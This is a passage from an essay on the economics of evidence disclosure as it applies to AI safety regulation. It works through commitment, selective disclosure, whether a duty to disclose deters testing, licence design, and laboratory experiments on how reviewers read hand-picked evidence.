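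Developers can differ in a similar way. A developer with a risky system might value a restricted licence nearly as much as a full one, while a developer with a safer system values the full licence much more. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives an example with this structure, which the next table restates in terms of licences, using numbers that fit his conditions. The developer with the risky system has bad evidence that it can hide, and the other developer has none.

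| | Refusal | Restricted licence | Full licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to a developer with a safer system | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Value to a developer with a risky system | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Regulator's payoff, safer system | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Regulator's payoff, risky system | 1 | −0.1 | −1 |

Suppose 40 per cent of developers have safer systems. Without commitment, the regulator can do no better than give everyone a restricted licence, for an average payoff of 1.54. Now suppose it promises to give a restricted licence to anyone who shows bad evidence, and to give each clean filing a full licence with probability 0.7 and refuse it otherwise. A developer with a risky system then gets an average payoff of 0.7 whether it shows or hides its bad evidence, so it is willing to show it. The regulator's average payoff rises to 1.58. To keep its promise, it has to refuse 30 per cent of clean filings even though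 it knows they all come from safer systems.

The improvement is small, and it depends on the regulator knowing what each kind of developer wants. If the developer of a risky system valued a restricted licence at 0.6 instead of 0.7, it would hide its evidence and the plan would fail.

Hancart also gives a general test for when commitment is worthless. In his model of a reviewer and a filer with a finite number of strategies, commitment adds nothing if the reviewer's payoff changes smoothly when the reviewer slightly alters its best rule. In the licence example the payoff jumps, because every developer with bad evidence would hide it if the regulator refused slightly fewer clean filings. The payoff also jumps in the aircraft example with a small fine if the FAA approves slightly more clean filings than it promised. Without a fine, a small change in the dean's salaries changes his average error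 only slightly, so he gains nothing by committing.

A promise can also help when the reviewer has an unusual objective. Lipman considers a filer whose value can be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, with 1,000 twice as likely as each other number. Every filer can prove its value except one worth 1,000, which has no evidence. If the reviewer cares only about being exactly right, everyone stays silent, and the reviewer guesses 1,000 and is right with probability 2/1,001. If it promises to treat silence as 0, all the other filers prove their values and it is right with probability 999/1,001. But the promise treats the best filers as worthless. If the reviewer instead minimizes squared error, the promise raises the average squared error from about 1,835 to 1,998. Squared error is closer to a safety regulator's objective, because a regulator usually cares how wrong it is.

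### Several developers and one approval

Competition between filers does not in itself make commitment useful. In *Mechanisms with Evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) study problems with several filers, such as choosing which one should receive a single prize. They find that in a broad class of these problems, the reviewer gains nothing from commitment or from choosing at random.

Suppose a regulator has one place in a trial, and two developers want it. Quality is uniform on 0 to 1, as in the earlier model. The first developer has a 50 per cent chance of holding a test result and the second has a 90 per cent chance, so if they stay silent, their expected qualities are 0.41 and 0.24. The best rule, as Lipman describes it, favours the first developer, which gets the place unless the second proves a quality above 0.41. In that case, the place goes to whichever proves the higher quality.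 The regulator would make the same choice if it read both filings and picked the developer with the higher expected quality, so it doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance. Each developer's best strategy is also the same whatever the other one does.

This result requires every type of a given filer to rank the possible decisions in the same order or exactly the reverse order, with the same relative strength of preference. Hancart designed his example to show that the result can fail when this condition isn't met.

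### Telling filers what to show

When the regulator can read only part of the evidence, filers need to know in advance which part will persuade it. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) gives an example with five facts, each as likely to support the speaker's case as not. The listener wants to agree if at least three support it, but the speaker can present only two.

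If the listener accepts any two supporting facts, it makes a mistake in 10 of the 32 possible cases, those where exactly two facts support the speaker. If it accepts only neighbouring pairs, such as the second and third facts, it makes a mistake in five cases. In four of them, it wrongly accepts because the only two supporting facts are neighbours. In the other, it wrongly rejects because the supporting facts are the first, third and fifth, and none of them are neighbours.

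A regulator with five safety tests could do slightly better by dividing them into a group of three and a group of two, and asking for two passes from the same group. Any system with at least three passes must have two in one group, so the regulator never wrongly refuses. It wrongly approves only when a system has exactly two passes and both are in the same group, which happens in four cases.

The regulator will want to follow this rule once developers know about it, even though the rule may look arbitrary. A developer that shows two passes from different groups reveals that it has no better pair, so it has too few passes for approval. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the regulator will always want to follow the best rule in their model once developers know it, and that this rule never needs a lottery. The regulator has to publish the rule so that developers know which passes to show, but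 it doesn't need the power to bind itself.

The best rule may also set a higher bar than the standard. In another of their examples, a speaker wants to prove that his average score on two tasks is at least 1/2, but can show only one score. The scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the listener accepts any score of 1/2 or more, it is wrong a quarter of the time, because the speaker shows the higher one. If it announces a bar of 2/3, it is wrong a sixth of the time.

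### Announcing a random check

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), the listener can choose what to check after hearing the speaker's claims. This makes random checks useful. Suppose a system has three safeguards, each equally likely to work or not, and is safe enough if at least two work. The regulator has time to test only one. It asks the developer to name two that work, picks one of them at random, and approves the system if that safeguard works.

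A system with two or three working safeguards always passes. Three of the eight equally likely systems have only one working safeguard, and these pass half the time, so the regulator is wrong in 1.5 cases out of eight, or about 19 per cent of the time. Without a random choice, it would be wrong at least 25 per cent of the time. For example, if it approved any developer that could show that the first or the second safeguard worked, it would wrongly approve two systems, the one in which only the first worked and the one in which only the second did.

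The coin toss makes the developer accountable for both claims, although the regulator tests only one. If developers knew which claim the regulator would test, they could say anything about the other. But a random check doesn't always help. In the example with two scores, the listener is wrong a quarter of the time when one score is checked at random, compared with a sixth of the time under the fixed bar of 2/3.

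A regulator may not need to bind itself in advance to toss the coin. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model with two facts to check, the best rule is credible, meaning that the speaker has a best strategy that gives the listener no reason to depart from the rule. In the safeguard example, if developers with one working safeguard are equally likely to name either of the others, the regulator has no reason to prefer testing either claim and can leave the choice to chance.

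For a safety filing, the regulator could ask for a list of every test and its result, then demand the full records of a few tests chosen at random. This would discourage a developer from reporting a failure as a pass, but not from leaving a test off the list.

### Entry fees and licences

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that deter providers of unsafe systems from applying. The regulator charges an entry fee and publishes a set of licences. Each licence sets how much a provider may earn depending on the evidence the regulator later collects from its system. The aim is that providers who meet the requirements expect a profit after the fee, while the others expect none and stay away.

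For example, suppose a safe system passes a test 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 60 per cent. A licence is worth 1 if the system passes and nothing if it fails, and the fee is 0.75. The provider of a safe system then expects to gain 0.15 and the provider of an unsafe one to lose 0.15, so only the first has a reason to apply, and the regulator doesn't have to find out which systems are safe.

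Singh and colleagues prove that a set of licences can perfectly separate compliant from non-compliant systems only if every mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. The set of non-compliant evidence distributions must also be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. Checklists often break the first condition. Suppose a provider must score at least 80 in both cybersecurity and biology. One of its models scores 95 and 70, and another scores 70 and 95. Each fails the checklist, but if the provider sends half of its users' requests to each model, its service scores 82.5 on both and qualifies. Licences that exclude this mixture also exclude a single model that scores 82.5 on both, because the evidence is the same.

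The method also relies on Singh and colleagues' assumption that the evidence is a random sample of the system's behaviour. If the provider of the unsafe system could run the test five times and submit one pass, it would succeed 99 per cent of the time and expect to gain 0.24 after the fee. A regulator that uses licences like these therefore has to run the test itself or know how many times the provider ran it.

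## Do rules on disclosure change which tests are run?

A developer chooses which tests to run as well as which results to show, and a reviewer often sees neither choice. The earlier models mostly took the filer's results as given and focused on how to get the filer to disclose them. When the filer also decides how much to test, requiring it to disclose every result can lead it to run fewer tests, which leaves the reviewer with fewer results.

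### How a duty to disclose can stop a test

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reached the paradoxical conclusion that a seller will test its product and disclose the result unless disclosure is mandatory. Their model assumes that testing is free, as Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) note in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, but the reasoning is easier to follow when a test costs something.

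Suppose a reviewer rates each system by its percentage chance of being safe, and each point is worth 1 to the filer. A test costs 5 and shows for certain whether the system is safe. Before the test, the filer and the reviewer know only that the system has a 40 per cent chance of being unsafe.

If the regulator can enforce a duty to disclose test results, a filer that discloses nothing cannot have run the test, so the reviewer rates it 60. A filer that runs the test gets a rating of 100 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. This also averages 60, but the test costs 5, leaving the filer with 55. Filers therefore don't run the test, and the reviewer learns nothing.

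Without the duty, a filer can test in secret and hide a failure. If the reviewer still rated silent filers 60, testing would bring

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 − 5 = 79,

so every filer would test. Silence would then mean failure, and the reviewer would rate it 0. Filers would go on testing, because testing brings 55 and silence brings nothing. In equilibrium the reviewer learns which systems are safe, and the filers are 5 points worse off than under the duty.

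How harshly the reviewer should rate silence now depends on what the test costs. At a cost of 45, two outcomes are possible. If the reviewer rates silence at 60, a secret test raises a filer's average rating by only 0.6 × 40 = 24, so nobody tests and the rating of 60 is correct. If the reviewer rates silence at 0, a test raises the average by 60, so everyone tests and the rating of 0 is correct. When the pool was fixed, a reviewer who assumed the worst about an optional test misjudged most of the silent filers. Here that assumption can become correct, because filers run the test to avoid the low rating. If the test costs more than 60, no filer will run it however harsh the reviewer is, and assuming the worst is again a mistake.

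### When the duty is still worth having

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms with different costs of learning how dangerous their products are, and consumers who can't tell whether a firm that discloses nothing knows the risk. Without a duty to disclose, more firms investigate than with one, and more good news reaches consumers. But firms hide bad news, and consumers overestimate the risk of products whose makers never investigated. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, but say they found no simple condition that determines which is better.

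The trade-off appears if we change the example so that the test costs 5 for half of filers and 80 for the other half. The last column gives the average squared error of the ratings, as in the salary example.

| Rule | Filers who test | Rating after silence | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | None | 60 | 2,400 |
| No duty | Those with low costs | 43 | 1,714 |
| Duty to disclose, with another reason to test | Those with low costs | 60 | 1,200 |

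The last row describes filers that would run the test even if no reviewer ever saw the result, perhaps because their engineers need it. For them, a duty to disclose doesn't discourage testing, and it reveals the failures. It also protects filers that can't afford the test, whose rating falls to 43 when filers that failed can pass as untested.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose, because sellers who may stay silent investigate too much. Suppose the filer can repair a system that fails, and the repaired system is worth 30 after repair costs. Knowing the result is worth 0.4 × 30 = 12 on average. Under the duty to disclose, testing raises the filer's average rating by exactly 12, so the filer runs the test when it costs less than 12. Without the duty, the filer would also run a test costing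 15, which is more than the information is worth.

This argument holds only if the filer collects the whole benefit of finding a fault, and in safety much of that benefit goes to the people the fault would have hurt. If the filer collected only 10 of the 30, its gain from testing would be 4, and under the duty to disclose it would skip a test that costs 5 and is worth 12. Polinsky and Shavell expect firms to investigate too little under such a duty for a similar reason. When demand is linear, a firm gains only half of the information's value to society. Schweizer (2017), in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, finds that a party without overwhelming bargaining power may investigate too little even when it is free to stay silent.

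In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, mandatory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent if firms must compensate everyone their products harm, whether or not they were careless. Consumers no longer need to know the risk because they will be compensated, and firms still have a reason to test for it because they will pay for the harm. That reason is weaker for a developer whose system could do more damage than the company could pay for.

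### Deliberate ignorance

Shavell's conclusion also assumes that buyer and seller know equally little before anyone investigates. Bar-Gill and Porat give the example of a woman who has lived in her house for ten years and suspects that there is water under the foundations. If she would have to show buyers a surveyor's report, she may prefer not to hire one. Sellers of sound houses investigate to stand out, while sellers who suspect a problem avoid investigating so that buyers will assume their houses are average.

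Suppose half of developers (the strong ones) privately think their system is 90 per cent likely to be safe, and the other half (the weak ones) think theirs is 30 per cent likely to be. The test costs 5 again, a repaired system is worth 30, and developers must disclose what they find. If every strong developer tests, buyers can infer that any untested system comes from a weak developer, so it is worth only 30. A weak developer then does better by testing, which gives it an expected 30 + 0.7 × 30 − 5 = 46. But if half of the strong developers can't afford the test, the average rating for untested systems is 50. That is more than 46, so the weak developers, whose systems are the most likely to have faults, don't test.

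Penalties for withholding results can add to the problem. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, notes that a seller with a duty to disclose can escape liability either by disclosing whatever it learns or by learning nothing. In the earlier aircraft example, a large enough fine made manufacturers disclose all the bad evidence, so the FAA could approve clean filings. Now suppose the evidence comes from test flights that a manufacturer can skip without the FAA noticing. If it skips them, it can send a clean filing and be sure of approval. If it runs them, its chance of approval is 2/3. Every manufacturer would therefore skip the flights, half of the designs with clean filings would be bad, and the FAA would go back to refusing everyone.

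Letting sellers stay silent about what they find might encourage them to investigate. Bar-Gill and Porat find that this rule can be better than mandatory disclosure, for instance when the seller can use what it learns to fix the problem before the sale. But they point out that a buyer can ask, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" If the law requires a truthful answer, the seller effectively has a duty to disclose. A right to stay silent therefore has to include a right to lie, which few safety regulators would grant.

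Bar-Gill and Porat suggest a compromise in which the seller has to disclose what it knows only after the contract is concluded. The seller then has more reason to investigate than if it had to disclose beforehand, and the buyer still learns about the fault in time to repair it. A safety regulator using this rule would learn about a system's faults only after approving it, which is acceptable only for faults that do little damage before the operator can fix them.

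A regulator that can refuse approval has a simpler remedy. In the first example, the duty to disclose deterred testing because an untested system still got a rating of 60. Suppose approval is worth 100, and the regulator refuses any system with less than a 90 per cent chance of being safe. A developer that doesn't test then gets nothing, while one that tests can expect 60 − 5 = 55, even though it must disclose a failure. A duty to disclose therefore does little to discourage tests that a developer needs for approval. It discourages testing most when the system is already approved, because a new result can then lead to the loss of that approval and may bring the developer no benefit.

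### Testing out of sight

In Henry's *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (2009), the filer decides how much research to do and which results to show, and the reviewer sees only those results. Suppose a filer chooses in advance how many times to run the pass-or-fail test that safe systems pass 90 per cent of the time and unsafe ones 50 per cent. Each run lowers the filer's payoff by 20 points, and the reviewer initially considers the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

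If the reviewer can count the runs, testing leaves the average rating at 50 and only adds to the filer's costs, so the filer runs no tests. If the reviewer can't count them, expects two and treats a missing result as a failure, the filer's average payoff is 4 with no tests, roughly 0 with one and 10 with two. A third test would reduce it to below 6. The filer therefore runs two tests and gains nothing by hiding a result. Its average payoff is 40 points lower than if the reviewer could count the runs, but the reviewer is better informed because the filer runs two tests instead of none.

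Henry also finds that, in general, filers do more research when nobody observes it, and disclose all of it. The extra research can benefit society, and a duty to disclose then does harm by removing the filer's reason to do it. A duty is more attractive in the cases he identifies where filers withhold evidence.

Henry's filer decides in advance how much research to do, so it does not respond to a failure by testing again. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, describe a model by Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) in which the filer privately runs one experiment after another, each with two possible outcomes, and then chooses which outcomes to show. It can therefore keep testing until it gets a good result. For simplicity, suppose the filer knows whether its system is safe, and each run of the same pass-or-fail test costs 5 per cent of the value of approval.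 If the reviewer asks for one pass, even an unsafe system needs only two runs on average to get it, so every filer will get a pass and the reviewer will learn nothing from it about safety.

If the reviewer asks for 12 passes, a safe system needs about 13 runs, which cost 67 per cent of the value of approval. An unsafe system needs 24, which cost 120 per cent, so its developer doesn't apply. The reviewer can then tell safe systems from unsafe ones without seeing any failed runs. As tests get cheaper, the reviewer has to ask for more passes. If each run cost 0.1 per cent of the value of approval, an unsafe developer could collect 12 passes for 2.4 per cent, and the reviewer would have to ask for more than 500.

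*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) models a filer who designs each test after seeing the earlier results. The filer must disclose its tests in order, starting with the first, but can stop disclosing at any point. In Lou's example, a professor wants a raise, and there is a 20 per cent chance that his research is good. The dean gives a small raise if that chance reaches about 40 per cent and a big one if it reaches 80 per cent. If the dean could watch the testing, the professor would choose a test that passes all good research and three-eighths of bad research, because a pass would then be just enough for the small raise.

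When the dean can't watch, a professor who has passed this test can secretly take a conclusive one and disclose it only if he passes. The dean must then suspect that anyone who discloses only the first pass has failed the second test. The professor does best with a stricter first test, which only one in 16 pieces of bad research would pass. Passing it raises the chance that the research is good to 80 per cent and earns him the big raise, so he has no reason to test further. These pass rates give him the big raise 25 per cent of the time (the figure in Lou's preliminary draft is 40). He is worse off than when the dean can watch, and the dean is better informed.

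Secrecy can also leave the reviewer worse informed. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a filer that can learn as much as it likes for free but is limited in what it can prove. In one example, the chance of good news starts at 25 per cent. The filer gains 1 if the reviewer's estimate of that chance rises to at least 40 per cent, and 3 if it rises to at least 80 per cent. If the reviewer were watching, the filer would choose a test that can raise the estimate to 80 per cent.

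Now suppose the reviewer can't see the test, and the filer's only proof is a certificate that the chance is at least 50 per cent. If the reviewer took the certificate to mean 80 per cent, the filer could secretly switch to a weaker test that earned the certificate more often. The reviewer therefore has to take it to mean only 50 per cent, and the filer chooses a test that reaches exactly that level. The filer reports everything it learns, but it deliberately chose a test that would tell it little. If the certificate required 90 per cent, the filer would choose a test that reaches 90, and the reviewer would learn more than if it could see the test.

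Escudé shows that the reviewer learns everything if the filer can prove only conclusive good news. That solution requires learning to be free and a conclusive test to exist, and few safety tests are conclusive. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) supports a more modest version of the advice. In its model, testing is costly and sellers choose their own tests, usually simple pass-or-fail ones. Raising the standard for certification can give buyers better information while reducing what sellers spend on testing.

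Making the first test public doesn't end selective disclosure. Dai and colleagues study a filer that commits publicly to one experiment, discloses its outcome, and may then run others in private and show only the results it likes. Their example is drug companies, which register the trials they need for approval and sometimes run unregistered ones afterwards. If the reviewer knows how many further experiments the filer can run, the filer can prove it has hidden none by running that many uninformative experiments and disclosing them all.

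If the reviewer is unsure how many experiments the filer can run, its suspicion of hidden ones depends on the verdict that the first test leads to. A filer that has already won the best verdict, or whose system the test has proved bad, can't gain from more experiments, so the reviewer has no reason to suspect any. A filer left with a middling verdict, such as a restricted licence, can gain by trying for a better one and hiding the attempts that fail. When the reviewer is uncertain enough about the number of experiments, this suspicion makes the filer gain less than it could have with a binding promise to stop. Whether the reviewer learns more as a result depends on the equilibrium. If there is no upper limit on the number of experiments, the filer may reveal everything in the public test, because the reviewer would assume the worst about any question the test left open.

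### Requiring the tests as well as the results

The best reply to the worry that mandatory disclosure deters testing is to require the tests too. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also make firms disclose what they find, since the duty to disclose could no longer discourage testing. In the example with two costs, ordering the low-cost filers to test and disclose the results cuts the average squared error from 1,714 to 1,200, and those filers spend no more on testing than they would without any rule.

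But the regulator has to know which filers those are. If it ordered every filer to test, half would pay 80 for a result that might be worth less. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough about firms' costs to get this right.

The regulator also has to know which hazards to test for and how severe the tests should be. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and did not require them to test the durability of the brake cables. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but no longer, and did not have to test whether the smoke was toxic. A manufacturer that suspected its cables were weak could comply fully and never find out. The developer of a new kind of system is likely to know better than the regulator which test would go badly. A loosely specified requirement lets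 the developer choose the version of the test that its system is most likely to pass, much as Escudé's filer does.

Finally, the regulator has to know whether the test took place, and how many times. If the FAA can see whether the test flights happened, a manufacturer can't avoid bad evidence by not flying, and the fine for withholding works again. Lists of required tests and registers of planned ones can provide some of this information.

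Developers will run tests the regulator doesn't require only if they have their own reasons to. The most common reason is probably to find faults while they can still fix them. Requiring developers to disclose those results does little harm as long as the regulator judges the repaired system. If the regulator holds a fault against a developer even after it has been repaired, the developer is safest not looking for more.

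## How do people read selected evidence in experiments?

The models so far assume that filers withhold whatever they benefit from withholding and that reviewers draw the right conclusion from what is missing. Economists test both assumptions by paying people, usually students, to play short disclosure games. Most people who play the filer behave roughly as the theory predicts, but a minority are more honest. Those who play the reviewer realize that the evidence is selected but don't correct for it enough.

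### An experiment with two urns

Farina and colleagues tested the theory of showing the best *K* of *N* results in an experiment with 414 undergraduates at Columbia University and New York University. Each round used an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. The urn contained balls marked A, B, C or D, in proportions that depended on its colour.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
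| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The red urn represents a safe system, and a ball marked A represents the best test result. The filer sees the urn's colour and *N* balls drawn from it, then shows the reviewer up to *K* of them. The filer can hide balls but can't change the letters on them. The reviewer then states how likely the urn is to be red. The filer earns more the higher this estimate is, whatever the urn's colour, while the reviewer does best by stating its true belief.

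Each student kept the same role for 30 rounds and played each round with a randomly chosen partner. After every round, both players saw the colour of the urn and all the balls the filer had held. Farina and colleagues analysed the last 15 rounds, after the students had had a chance to learn. The experiment had six versions, with *K* at 1 or 3 and *N* equal to *K*, 10 or 50, and each student played only one. Both players knew *K* and *N*.

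The next table shows what filers disclosed and how far reviewers overestimated the chance of a red urn. In the average grade, an A counts as 4, and a D or an empty place counts as 1. A filer who showed balls at random would average 2.50.

| Balls the filer could show | Balls drawn | Share of places filled | Average grade | Reviewers' overestimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 2.31 | 6.6 |
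| 1 | 10 | 100% | 3.63 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 3.61 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 2.27 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 3.24 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | 3.54 | 12.1 |

When filers could show every ball they had, they left about a third of the places empty. The theory explains some of this, because a filer loses nothing by hiding a D if the reviewer assumes that an empty place means a D. But it allows for only about a quarter of the places to be empty. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, filers almost always had something good to show, so they left very few places empty and showed their best balls. 56 per cent of filers did exactly what the theory predicts in at least 80 per cent of the rounds analysed.

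### How far reviewers correct for selection

If the filer has only one ball and it is an A, the chance that the urn is red is 0.45/0.55, or 82 per cent. The reviewers' average guess was also 82 per cent. If the filer has 50 balls, even a yellow urn fails to yield an A only about once in 200 times. When such a filer always shows its best ball, seeing an A therefore leaves the chance of red at about 50 per cent. Reviewers guessed 64 per cent on average, which implies that they gave the A a likelihood ratio of 1.8 instead of one close to 1.

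Some filers didn't always show their best ball, so the right guess was not exactly 50. Farina and colleagues therefore compare each guess with the best one a reviewer could have made given how filers in that version behaved. By this standard, reviewers were too optimistic in all six versions, though the evidence is weaker for the version with three balls out of ten. For filings with the same average grade, the guess should have fallen by 26 points when the number of balls rose from 1 to 50, but it fell by 17. With three balls to show, it should have fallen by 43 points but fell by 28, so reviewers made about two-thirds of the necessary correction in both cases.

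Reviewers made errors of similar size when the filer showed nothing and when it showed selected balls. When it showed nothing, their guesses were 10 points too high if it had one ball and 15 points too high if it had three. When it showed selected balls, their guesses were 5 to 12 points too high. They did better when the filer showed everything it had. Their guesses were then 5 points too high with one ball and 3 points too low with three, and the second error was too small to distinguish from chance.

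Selection did more damage overall than silence because it was more common. Filers with one ball disclosed nothing about a third of the time, while reviewers whose filers had 50 saw selected evidence nearly every time. Selection probably does more damage in safety filings too, since a developer with hundreds of test results seldom needs to leave a section blank.

Farina and colleagues can explain both mistakes by assuming that some reviewers are sophisticated and the rest take filings at face value, ignoring missing items and treating hand-picked ones as a random sample. A second experiment with a different design led to similar conclusions.

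### Why filers stay silent

In the simplest disclosure games, unravelling should lead nearly every filer to disclose. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found instead that filers disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many reviewers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. Filers who withheld more said they expected reviewers to be more lenient about silence, and on average the filers' expectations were accurate.

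The earlier example of test scores shows why feedback matters. Suppose the reviewer assumes that a filer who stays silent has a score of 0.3. Filers with scores below 0.3 then stay silent, and their average is 0.15, so the reviewer rates them twice as highly as it should. If the reviewer later sees their true scores, it can lower its estimate to 0.15. Filers with scores between 0.15 and 0.3 then start to disclose, and the unravelling continues. A reviewer who never sees the scores has no reason to change its estimate, so the filers have no reason to disclose more.

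*Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) reviews earlier experiments and reports that unravelling fails more often when the filer is less likely to have any information, as King and Wallin (1991) and Dickhaut and colleagues (2003) found. This is consistent with Dye's theory, in which a filer with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. But in the theory, reviewers lower their assessment of a silent filer by the right amount, and the experiments suggest that most reviewers would lower it by less.

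### Filers who dislike deceiving people

In every version of the urn experiment, Farina and colleagues found a minority of filers they call deception averse. When the urn was red, these filers showed their best balls like everyone else. When it was yellow, they held back good balls that might have misled the reviewer, and often showed their worst. They made up 9 per cent of filers in the version with three balls out of ten, 17 per cent with three out of 50, and 18 per cent with one out of one.

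Because of these filers, the filings contained more information than the theory predicts. The next table shows this with the correlation between the urn's colour and a reviewer's guess, which is 0 if the guess is unrelated to the colour and 1 if it is always right. The first column of results assumes filers follow the theory and an ideal reviewer reads their filings. The second assumes an ideal reviewer reads the filings students actually sent. The third uses the students' own guesses.

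| Version | Filers follow the theory, ideal reviewer | Actual filers, ideal reviewer | Actual filers, actual reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ball of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 ball of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 ball of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 balls of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 balls of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 balls of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The difference is largest with 50 balls, where selective filers can nearly always produce an A and only deception-averse filers reveal a yellow urn. A reviewer who assumed that every filer was selective would have missed this information. The students also missed much of it, but because they allowed too little for selection.

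The share of honest filers may well be lower among companies than in the experiment. With three balls out of 50, deception-averse filers earned about 14 points less per round than those who followed the theory, or about 17 US cents at the experiment's exchange rate. But a developer that volunteers a damaging test result may lose its approval. Companies also decide as groups, and the employee who would have disclosed the result may not be the one who signs the filing.

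### When a promise has value after all

Hart and colleagues proved that, under their conditions, a reviewer gains nothing by committing to a schedule of rewards in advance. Osun and Ozbay (2025), in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, tested this prediction in a simple evidence game and found instead that, with commitment, the reviewer judged filers more accurately and filers earned more.

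Osun and Ozbay explain the result by lying aversion. The theorem allows for only a slight preference for telling the truth, enough to decide between options with equal rewards. A filer with a stronger dislike of hiding evidence may disclose unfavorable evidence even when this lowers its reward, and a reviewer who can commit to rewards in advance can take this into account when setting them.

In the salary example, if the dean makes no promise, the professors worth 30 hide their evidence, he pays every silent professor 50, and the average squared error is 150. Now suppose that professors with bad evidence dislike hiding it as much as losing 10 in salary. Without a promise, they still hide it, because admitting it would lower their salary by 20. But if the dean promises 43 for admitted bad evidence and 53 for silence, admitting it lowers their salary by only 10, so they are willing to do it.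 The average squared error falls to 67.

The gain shrinks if fewer professors dislike hiding bad evidence. If only one in five of those with bad evidence does, the dean does best to promise about 41 and 51, and the error is 135, which is still below 150. But the dean has to know roughly how strong the dislike is. If he offers too little for admissions, nobody makes them, and if he offers too much, he overpays people whose evidence he has already seen.

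### Requiring a fixed number of results

Regulators often respond to concealment by making disclosure compulsory. Farina and colleagues consider a rule that requires the filer to show exactly *K* items. Filers with 10 or 50 balls already filled at least 95 per cent of the places, so the rule would have changed almost nothing, and they would still have chosen the best balls.

The rule has more effect when *K* equals *N*, because filers must then show everything. But it also stops deception-averse filers from hiding a good ball when the urn is yellow, which is one way they avoid misleading reviewers. Farina and colleagues estimate that the filings would become slightly less informative, by 0.02 on the correlation scale with one ball and 0.04 with three. Reviewers might still benefit, because they read complete filings better than incomplete ones. In a simulation of the one-ball version, the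 correlation between the urn and reviewers' guesses stayed at 0.32 if reviewers read filings as before, and rose to 0.34 if they learned to read complete filings correctly on average.

These estimates are a weak argument against a duty to disclose failed safety tests. The benefit lost under the rule comes from filers who know their system is unsafe and deliberately withhold a favourable result. An honest developer who knew its system was unsafe could say so, but the experiment didn't let filers send their own messages.

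Farina and colleagues also discuss rules against selection, and say that the reviewer always benefits when a regulator asks for more items. The students' results agree with this for ten balls, where allowing three balls instead of one raised the correlation for actual reviewers from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.15, which was not statistically significant but gives no sign of a benefit. Asking a developer with 50 results for three reports instead of one may therefore achieve little. Reviewers with limited attention may also read a long filing less well than a short one.

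The regulator could also specify which items the filer must show, so that it has fewer to choose from. This can backfire, because selection sometimes makes a filing more informative. Cutting the pool from ten balls to three lowered the information available to an ideal reviewer from 0.82 to 0.73, although it made almost no difference to the students. The regulator could instead require a summary of all the evidence, as nutrition labels summarize data about food. A summary leaves out detail, and somebody has to verify its accuracy.

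### Choosing what to check

Reviewers can often check part of a filing themselves. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) studies this with games in which the filer knows two numbers between 1 and 9, and the reviewer wants to accept only if their sum reaches a threshold, 9 in one set of games and 11 in another. The filer always wants to be accepted and claims a value for each number. In one version the reviewer can't check either claim, in another the reviewer picks one number to see, and in a third the filer picks which number to reveal.

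Reviewers earned significantly more when they could see one of the filer's numbers than when they had only claims. Who picked the number made no significant difference to their earnings, as Glazer and Rubinstein's theory allows. When filers picked, they almost always revealed their higher number, and reviewers looked mainly at whether it was high enough. When reviewers picked, they checked the lower claim about a third of the time and looked mainly at whether the number matched the claim.

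Burdea and colleagues describe an experiment by Penczynski and Zhang in which readers were less sceptical when they could choose which of several senders to deal with, possibly because choosing gave them an illusion of control. Burdea and colleagues suggest that reviewers who pick what to check might become less sceptical in the same way. An inspector who samples a safety case can choose only from what the operator put in it, so finding the sampled pages in order is little evidence about results that the operator left out.

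### Bad news that the filer volunteers

Lawyers sometimes reveal a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can, a tactic known as stealing thunder. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle tested it on mock jurors. The fact did less harm when the side it hurt revealed it first, and the jurors found that side more credible. Dolnik, Case and Williams reported in 2003 that the advantage shrank when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to jurors.

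A failure should count in full even when the filer discloses it, so a reviewer who reacted like these jurors would underestimate the hazard. Regulators reading a safety filing also seldom have the protection that worked in the later study, an opposing lawyer who points out the tactic.

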